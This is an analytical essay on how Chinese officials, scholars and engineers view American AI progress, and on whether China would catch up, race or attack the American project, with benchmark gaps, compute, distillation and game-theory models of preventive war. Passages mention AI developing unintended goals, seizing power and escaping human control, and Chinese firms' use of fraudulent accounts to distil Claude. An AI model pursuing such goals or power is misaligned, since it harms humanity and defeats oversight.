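Experts who speak to Global Times know what its editors want, so their confidence may not be genuine. But they consistently admit that the United States is ahead, expect China to catch up and deny that the winner would take everything. Someone who sincerely held these opinions would see little reason for a crash programme.

### Why Chinese analysts doubt American sincerity

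*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, offers an explanation for this reaction. Zhang thinks most Chinese observers cannot quite believe that Americans mean what they say about AI. Political analysts in Beijing read the same papers, blogs and social media as their American counterparts, but look for the real motive in balance sheets and opinion polls. Many expect to find a coordinated plot against China, and overlook both the sincere convictions of American AI leaders and the quarrels among them.

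At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years. She said Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI could make a country vastly more powerful, so he wants democracies to stay ahead and supports export controls. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really all. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic frightened many ordinary Americans, but Chinese observers were sceptical.

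Zhang relies on a few conversations and online comments, which cannot establish what the Politburo's advisers think. But her account fits the official replies to Amodei, and it suggests that Chinese leaders might hear an American warning and not believe it. An American company that warned of approaching superintelligence would also be advertising its product and strengthening the case for export controls, and a suspicious analyst would notice this. The more urgent the warning, the more it might look like a trick. Chinese leaders would then learn more from something American AI had visibly done, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than from anything an American executive told them.

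### Doubts about the technology

Other Chinese writers are more sceptical of AI itself than of the people who make it. In June the Party journal Hongqi Wengao published an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What We Need More of as AI Gets Stronger"). Yang describes AI as a tool of production in the Marxist sense, an extension of human labour and intelligence with no will or values of its own. He rejects the idea that it is "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He warns that people who panic about machines replacing humans, or who worship algorithms, could lead the country into a "strategic misjudgement".

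Yang writes that China still depends on others for the best training chips, that foreign companies control the most popular software for building models, and that the West led most of the main breakthroughs from deep learning to large language models. He thinks China is good at improving what others have invented, and so tends to have to catch up whenever a new generation of technology arrives. He counts its electricity supply, complete range of industries, data and the state's power to concentrate resources as China's strengths. He expects foreign pressure to push China away from the Western approach of using ever more chips and power.

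Yang thus recognises an American lead in detail but rejects the idea that AI could become more than a tool, which would make that lead frightening. On this view, the next generation of AI will be a better tool, and China can pursue it as it pursued the last one.

After the American government decided to call all AI "Super Intelligence", China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Scholars were more outspoken. Mei Yang, in an October article in the Greater Bay Area Review, saw the change as part of an American effort to turn AI into a project of national strategic competition. Jiang Yuhao thought the new name was covering up weak technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

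Jiang starts from the productivity paradox, that heavy spending on AI has not made the wider economy more efficient. Citing United Nations reports, he finds that the gains go mainly to data-centre operators and software developers, while productivity in other industries stagnates. He also invokes Polanyi's paradox, that people know how to do many things they cannot put into words. Jiang argues that today's models can handle only knowledge that people can write down as explicit rules, and that they do mostly repetitive work.

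Even if Jiang is right about productivity, that is not necessarily reassuring. Recursive self-improvement would begin among software developers and data centres, where he finds the gains, so AI could speed up its own development for some time before a textile factory became more efficient. Polanyi's paradox is a weaker objection in 2026 because AI has done work that is not repetitive. Within weeks of Jiang's article, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem without human help.

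### What laboratory staff say about self-improving AI

Chinese engineers take self-improvement more seriously than these scholars do. In June the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap while Anthropic described Mythos as edging closer to recursive self-improvement (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, LessWrong, 2026) reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories were discussing the subject openly by November. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

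These remarks suggest ambition more than alarm. A company that expects to build self-improving AI soon has less reason to fear that an American company will do so slightly earlier. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence. Alibaba's Eddie Wu did predict both in a 2025 speech, though he was also promoting his company's investments. If this impression is right, the companies expect self-improvement to give them better models but don't expect it to give anyone a lead that others can't close.

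The strongest statement came from someone less senior, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, in a personal essay published on 13 September that spread widely online. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations quickly on chips. He expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train the next model, so Liu was describing a modest form of AI self-improvement in his own work. He kept working because other companies would go ahead even if he stopped.

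As Zhang translates him, Liu saw two possible futures. In one, AI makes everyone better off, and in the other, a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI, an outcome he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had joined DeepSeek and stayed because it gave its models away.

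Liu's comparison implies that control of the most advanced AI could decide the future of the world, a belief missing from the official texts. He feared a company more than the American state, and his blog has no official standing. Still, several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the essay sympathetically, and most reader comments supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to remove it. Chinese leaders consult people from the same laboratories, so they could hear this argument from engineers they trust more than Amodei.

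### Qiushi and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published a warning about AI. According to jacquesthibs, the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that people never intended and threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan considers its wording on existential risk the strongest from any outlet of such authority.

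The case for taking the warning seriously rests on what the journal had printed before. Its 15 July issue contained a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, translated by Sinocism, arguing that technology should always remain a human tool. Wen Ping described thinking machines as science fiction that was gradually coming true, and called AI a strategic technology. Four months later, the journal warned about the end of humanity. Its editors answer to the Central Committee and would hardly print such a warning by accident. Officials who worry about AI safety can now cite it.

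The case against reading much into the November text is that little in it was new except the place of publication. The regulator's 2025 framework had already described a sudden leap in intelligence followed by a bid for power, and the expert commentary on it had already mentioned human survival. Some readers took the text as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. It did not call for slowing down, an odd omission if the leadership had concluded that the present course might kill everyone. It also appeared three days before Xi met Trump, and a solemn warning about AI is an easy way to appear responsible before a summit.

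The translation is ambiguous here too. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. That could mean a period of rapid progress like the one since ChatGPT, without AI improving itself. But the warning is about a threat to human survival, so it is about as serious on either reading.

Nothing suggests that the article changed what any ministry was doing, so the sceptical reading seems better on policy. The other reading seems better on ideas, because an idea previously confined to a regulator's guidance and scientists' interviews now had a place in the Party's own theory. The article also came closer than anything else in an authoritative outlet in 2026 to the reasoning behind American fears of superintelligence, though it went no further than the danger to humanity.

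### What no official has said

By early December, Chinese officials had publicly recognised that American models could be a serious threat to China's networks, that people might lose control of AI, and that AI could endanger the Party's rule. In the statements described here, no official claimed that an American superintelligence would decide the balance of power. The closest any came was in September, when Sun Lei, a Chinese representative at the United Nations, asked governments to be careful with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race (AsiaOne).

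Either disbelief or caution would explain this silence. Yang Jianlei's essay shows how easily Marxist theory supports disbelief. As for caution, a leader who said that American superintelligence would settle everything would be admitting that China might lose, encouraging Washington to go faster and undermining Chinese companies that sell AI abroad as good enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government that held this belief would stay silent 80 per cent of the time, and that one that didn't would always stay silent. Silence should then lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that China's leaders hold the belief only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

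Officials' public actions on AI safety are only slightly more informative. They issued guidelines for AI agents, revised a framework and promised further work on legislation, but a government would do these things even if it feared only hackers and badly behaved software. None of these measures would help China much if an American company's AI began to improve itself next year.

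## Responding by catching up

Chinese companies can try to catch up without direction from Beijing. They want customers and prestige, so they would chase American models even if the Politburo were unaware of superintelligence. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of what the leadership has recognised, but it affects how long the leadership can safely wait to respond.

### The gap in months

To measure the gap, evaluators usually take the best Chinese model, find the earlier American model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

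The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best predict all the scores. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own set of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills, on 70 narrow tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied two indexes to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

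| Source | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Clark, citing the British institute | Leading open models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
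| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. It was also much worse at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got past step 28. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was nearly true for web design and general text rankings, which the article mainly covered.

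Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage doesn't show how long catching up will take. If the leader scores 95 on a test and the follower 92, the missing three points may be for the hardest questions.

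All these methods compare released models, so they miss any models that American companies hold back. To allow for this, scaling01 also projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview. The trend lines pointed to late December 2026 for both Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu), about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's staff had already been using it for six weeks when it was announced, so the full delay would be about ten months. Even that estimate now looks too short, since both companies ran into trouble in November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

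In late 2026, China is probably five to eight months behind the American models on sale, and further behind those not yet released. Chinese leaders may well hear a smaller number. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, and a leader who listened to him would see little cause for alarm. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and leading figure at Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

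### Compute, money and power

Compute is a better guide to what Chinese companies can do next than test scores, which show what they can do now. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. The estimate added up the theoretical speed of each country's chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) instead compares companies' budgets, and finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Neither method measures how much of the time the chips are in use.

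With a tenth of the compute American companies have, Chinese companies ought to be more than seven months behind. They must be getting more out of each chip, borrowing from the Americans, or both.

The shortage could shrink or grow quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Astral Codex Ten cites, projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much. If the American government allowed the chip sales then under discussion, it would add only about twice as much. On these projections, China's short-run supply of compute depends more on American policy than on Chinese factories.

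Capital spending is just as lopsided. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Alibaba has promised about $17.5 billion a year. Building is cheaper in China, so the gap in what the money buys is somewhat smaller than the gap in spending, but not ten times smaller.

Electricity is China's strongest point, because China has added generating capacity much faster than the United States. Plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, since a data centre can draw more electricity if a Chinese chip uses twice as much as an American one for the same calculation. But spare electricity doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips of any kind.

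### Where the chips come from

Factories make chips by lithography, which projects patterns of light onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the only company that sells machines for it, ASML of the Netherlands, cannot get permission to sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese manufacturers don't publish how many AI chips they make, so outside estimates depend on guesses about how many chips come out working.

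Counting chips would also overstate what China can do with them. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a government research academy for telecommunications, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each one. Export controls give China a reason to solve these problems sooner, as experts point out in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), but China still couldn't build a factory within months.

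Chinese companies therefore still depend on American chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2025 they trained their best-known models mainly on chips stockpiled before the controls or smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The American agency that is supposed to stop the smuggling had about $50 million a year for the job.

Renting Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre was easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them into China. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran such chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. A US Commerce Department rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this overseas computing.

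The effects could be severe. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it may now not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These details come from anonymous insiders, some of whom may want the rule softened, though appearing delayed would not help either company with investors.

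### Efficiency, imitation and open release

A company with fewer chips can try to use them more efficiently. Epoch AI points out that this closes a gap only if the efficiency gains help the follower more than the leader. If both companies make their training twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

Chinese companies invent new methods, and scarcity pushes them to take risks that richer companies avoid. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for its comparable model, o1, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it released in November, matches models three to four times its size. But researchers need compute to find out whether a new idea works at scale, so the Americans probably have the advantage in invention.

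Followers can also rebuild what others have shown is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But even a company that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

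Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the models. This helps a company that is short of chips, because customers who download a model run it on their own hardware and the company can keep more of its chips for research. Other Chinese companies can also build on the model without repeating the work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes openness as a strategy that reinforces China's industrial dominance.

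Openness has won Chinese companies users. Over 30 days in September and October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's figures overstate the popularity of open models, though, because most people who use Claude don't go through it. American companies can also study whatever Chinese companies publish, so openness spreads Chinese technology more than it closes the gap. Some Chinese companies may stop releasing their models openly as they catch up. Epoch AI reported in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases.

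### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower benefit directly from the leader's spending, because the stronger "teacher" model supplies the training material for the weaker "student". In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely.

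This example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Government documents encourage the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they don't tell companies to use American models as teachers.

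The American complaint is about scale and deception. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September three US security agencies repeated the charge in an advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

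At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic also used its February announcement to justify controls on chip exports. Distillation is indeed common and legal, and American companies do it with their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors, and permitted work would not require thousands of fake accounts.

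Accounts differ on how much of China's progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that outsiders can hardly measure what any one campaign achieved.

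The best available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that distillation might make training several times more efficient across a broad range of skills, though Epoch calls its own evidence patchy. If the factor were four, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as though it had two-fifths. Distillation also needs little material. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

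Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller. R1 scored about 80 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 73 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 29 per cent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models can also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusations. A model trained on Claude's outputs might well be weak at tasks that Claude refuses to do, but so might a model whose developers cared more about web design than hacking.

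In the autumn of 2026, American companies got better at blocking distillation. A person familiar with GLM-5.5 told Reuters that these companies' safeguards were part of the reason for the model's delay. The model was already late when the new rule on overseas computing took effect, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. This modestly supports the American view. If the US official is right and the safeguards hold, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027.

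### The fast follower

*Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts comments from late 2024 in which the essayist Gwern wrote that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project" and explained why China might be content to come second. By his account, Chinese science rewards safe, incremental papers but is excellent at following up an idea once the target is clear and the government has given its orders. He thought nobody in China would risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from the top. China could leave the Americans to pursue AGI and, if they succeeded, would copy it, make it cheaply and win the market, as the carmaker BYD did with Tesla's idea.

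Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won the race. If it got AGI a year before China and demonstrated it, Xi would declare a national emergency and China would start racing in earnest. The United States would have one year to use its advantage, and could sabotage Chinese projects, try to get rival AGIs banned, sell the technology to China or enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that the advocates of racing had chosen any of these, and he saw little point in winning without a plan for that year.

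Gwern based this picture on Steve Hsu's report of "quiet confidence" in China, but described something closer to apathy, and Hsu corrected him. Hsu said that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, and that people he met in Beijing expected to get the computing they needed even if advanced lithography took some years. Hsu agreed that believers in an imminent singularity were rare in China, especially in top government posts.

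From outside, a country that is confident it can catch up is hard to tell apart from one that isn't interested in superintelligence. Both wait for others to find out what works, put their money into applications and make no dramatic announcements. But a country that means to catch up also needs engineers who can rebuild a new model quickly, factories that can put it to use and a steady supply of chips. China has the first two and is working on the third, so the view that it isn't interested fits its government's declared aims better than its industry's behaviour. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower".

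The strategy is sensible as long as the follower can always match a few months of the leader's progress within a few months.

### When seven months becomes twenty-eight

Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind an American one, and the American company's AI starts to speed up the company's research fourfold. Over the next seven months, the American company makes 28 months of progress at its old pace. The Chinese company makes seven, which brings it to where its rival was when the acceleration began. It would need another 28 months at its own pace to reach where the American company is by then.

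The gap is usually measured by how long ago an American model matched the best Chinese one. For the first seven months, the published figure would stay at seven months, so a Chinese leader who relied on it would get no warning. The figure would then start to rise, reaching about twelve months by the end of month fourteen, when the real gap would be 49 months of ordinary work.

The example assumes that the American acceleration arrives at once, holds steady and isn't limited by a shortage of chips for experiments. It also assumes, too pessimistically, that the Chinese company copies nothing and gets no help from its own AI. If the Chinese company also sped up fourfold when it reached the same point, the gap would stop growing at 28 months of ordinary progress, and the company would stay seven months behind on the calendar.

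But it probably wouldn't speed up as much. A company with ten times the compute can run many more AI researchers, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Distillation would also help less if the American company kept its best models for its own research.

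### RAND's model of the race

Whether China should race depends on what it expects to gain and on what the United States does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. In the game, exactly one of them develops AGI first.

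The winner receives A and the other country receives B, its benefit from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) on average and loses *c*, so racing is worthwhile if the gain is larger than *c*. With the illustrative values A = 10, B = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 1.2.

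| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.2 for that country, 4.8 for the other | 6.2 for that country, 3.8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

When *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would get if both held back. When *c* is 2, a country does worse by accelerating if its rival holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 3.8 instead of 5. Racing stops being the best choice only if the danger outweighs the gain and each country expects the other to hold back.

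A second version of the game runs in rounds, and in each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn something from the AI they have: C each if both keep to the baseline, or F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F.

In the dangerous case above, the square bracket equals 0.2. If the country gains 0.5 more per round from restraint because it spends its effort on useful applications, restraint holds when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, which makes the left side about 0.02, but fails when the chance is 80 per cent, which makes it 0.8. A country that concentrates on applications while AGI seems distant may therefore start to race when it seems close, even if its aims haven't changed.

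Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same payoffs, which is the least realistic part of the model for China. A fast follower thinks that coming second is nearly as good as coming first. If B, the payoff for coming second, is 9 instead of 4, the gain from racing falls from 1.2 to 0.2. In the model, even that gain would justify racing against an American sprint, because the only downside of accelerating is the shared danger. A real crash programme would be too expensive for such a small gain to justify. A shortage of chips weakens the case further, since extra effort would do little to improve China's chance of winning.

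If China's leaders recognised that the American lead could end in superintelligence, these numbers would change, but China could become either more or less likely to race. Leaders who feared American domination would see a much larger difference between A and B, and might race. If they instead feared losing control of AI, they would see a larger *c*, and might prefer restraint if they could trust Washington to show it too.

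### What a crash programme would need

If Beijing decided to race, its quickest move would be to combine the resources its AI companies already have. If four Chinese companies each had a tenth of the leading American company's compute, together they would have two-fifths. A joint programme would also need a few hundred of the best researchers and a body with the authority to make competitors share their secrets, perhaps the Central Science and Technology Commission. China has the money, the electricity and most of the people it would need.

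Pooling compute would end the competition between laboratories that led to DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, take chips away from the AI+ initiative's customers, and probably alert Washington, which could respond by pooling American compute. Once China had pooled its existing chips, further growth in compute would depend on new ones, and new factories take years to build.

There is little evidence that such a programme has begun. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China may push harder for AGI, but the plan only tells officials to "explore" paths to it. The limits on researchers' travel are consistent with a crash programme, but they also have simpler explanations. AI 2027 led its readers to expect shortages at private laboratories if the state collected chips for a national project. Moonshot and Z.ai are short of computing now, but the reported causes are American. If the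 state moved chips from underused local data centres to rescue these laboratories, that would be much stronger evidence of a crash programme.

A late start would matter little if American progress stayed at its ordinary pace and the best models remained on sale. Beijing could lose six months to indecision and recover much of that time by imitation. In the example of a fourfold acceleration, each month of hesitation widens the gap by three months. Even if a crash programme doubled the speed of Chinese research, China would still fall two months further behind every month. It could then catch up only by stealing the new methods or by making its own AI do research nearly as fast. Leaders who understood this would have more reason to try to stop the American project, or to bargain over it, than to try to catch up.

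## Responding by trying to stop the American project

If American AI began to improve itself, China could fall further behind every month, even while trying to catch up. If the Chinese government feared the result, it might instead try to slow the Americans down, by anything from covert sabotage to missile strikes. This would be a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Theorists of war have explained why governments sometimes launch preventive attacks, though doing so against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons seems a strange choice.

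### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. The second is that one side may be unable to commit to a settlement that suits both. For example, a rising power may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but the rival knows that nothing will force the rising power to keep that promise once it is much stronger.

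Suppose two countries share benefits worth 100 a year. A war now would leave each of them with 40 a year from then on. In a year, however, one of them will be strong enough to leave the other with only 5 a year. Over ten years, the weaker country would get 400 by fighting now. If it waited, it would get at most 145, even if its rival gave it the entire 100 in the first year. A promise of 45 a year, if kept, would leave both better off than war, but after the first year the stronger country would have no reason to keep the promise.

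Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, attacks by governments that see an advantage in striking first, and disputes over things that would change the balance of power in later disputes, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. The mechanism requires a large, fast shift in power. If the balance moved only slightly each year, the rising country could compensate the other as it went along, and neither would gain by fighting. Recursive self-improvement matters so much to the argument because it could extend the American lead from months to years within a single year, which might not leave time for bargaining.

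*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war to AI and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous. Private information is also a serious problem, because American companies have reason to exaggerate their progress to investors and the American government would have reason to play down a military project. Chinese leaders could therefore easily misjudge how much time they had left.

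### When an attack would pay

Even a government that expects to lose ground will not attack if the attempt is likely to fail or the retaliation would be too terrible. Roughly, an attack is worthwhile when

s × p × V > c.

*s* is the chance that the attack works, *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, *V* is the harm from domination, and *c* is the expected harm from retaliation. The left side is the harm the attacker expects to prevent. The following numbers are only illustrative, with *V* set at 100 and *c* at 20.

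| Belief that the project brings dominance (*p*) | Chance that the attack works (*s*) | Expected harm prevented | Worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 | Yes |

A government that puts *p* at 0.1 should not attack even if it is certain to succeed, because an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 10. One that puts *p* at 0.9 should attack as soon as its chance of success passes about 22 per cent. A country could therefore go from ignoring an American project to attacking it, with no change in its weapons, because its leaders had changed their minds about what the project would achieve.

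The attacker's expected loss, *c*, depends on the kind of attack. If the victim might never trace a piece of sabotage, *c* could be as low as 2, and even the sceptical government in the first row would gain slightly from it. If a missile strike carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, and the attacker valued that war at a loss of 500, *c* would be at least 50. With *s* at 0.8, the government would then have to put *p* above 0.6 before it struck. An open attack on American soil would therefore be very strong evidence that a government expects superintelligence, while low-level sabotage is poor evidence, since spies might attempt it against any important foreign industry.

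This calculation leaves out timing. A government that waits learns more about what the rival's AI can do, but its chance of stopping the project may shrink as the rival uses better AI to defend itself. The best time to attack might therefore come while the evidence for attacking is still weak.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would sit by while a rival pursued superintelligence alone. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or it might keep control and become as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Either way, other governments would have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

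They call the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Because they consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, they think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. A government that understood this would not try to get superintelligence alone, since it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. Their strategy combines this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive so that no rival gets far ahead.

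China is anything but passive in this account. It sees the American project, believes that the project threatens its survival, decides to act and is able to do so. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates these assumptions. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three claims and gives his own estimate for each:

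1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, either because the Party falls or because China ceases to be a great power (about 70 per cent).
2. If China expects this, it will attack, and will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

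Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively but the United States carries on or retaliates. The estimates are guesses, but anyone who accepts them should worry that this outcome is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working.

The first estimate seems high for China in 2026, since none of the official statements described earlier predicted such a loss of power. With a 30 per cent chance that Chinese leaders come to expect this, the overall figure would fall to about 11 per cent. Delaney expects their awareness to grow greatly in the coming years, though he thinks they may still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. He also says that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt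 that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they do, American success could take China by surprise.

Delaney distinguishes the prediction that MAIM will happen from the view that it should. Someone who thinks superintelligence can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who puts more weight on the danger of nuclear winter would want no MAIM threats at all.

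### Can such a threat work?

Nuclear deterrence relies on a clear event, the launch of a weapon, and an AI project has no equivalent. Recursive self-improvement would be hard to use as a red line because it comes in degrees, and Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power little by little so that no single step provoked a response. But he argues that an unclear red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks and increasing their severity.

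This reply is only partly convincing. Both sides can see on radar when an aircraft crosses a border, whereas American companies could cross a Chinese red line on AI without knowing it. By late 2026, American laboratories had arguably reached the early stages of AI self-improvement, and China was not known to have attacked in response, so if Beijing has a red line, it lies further on.

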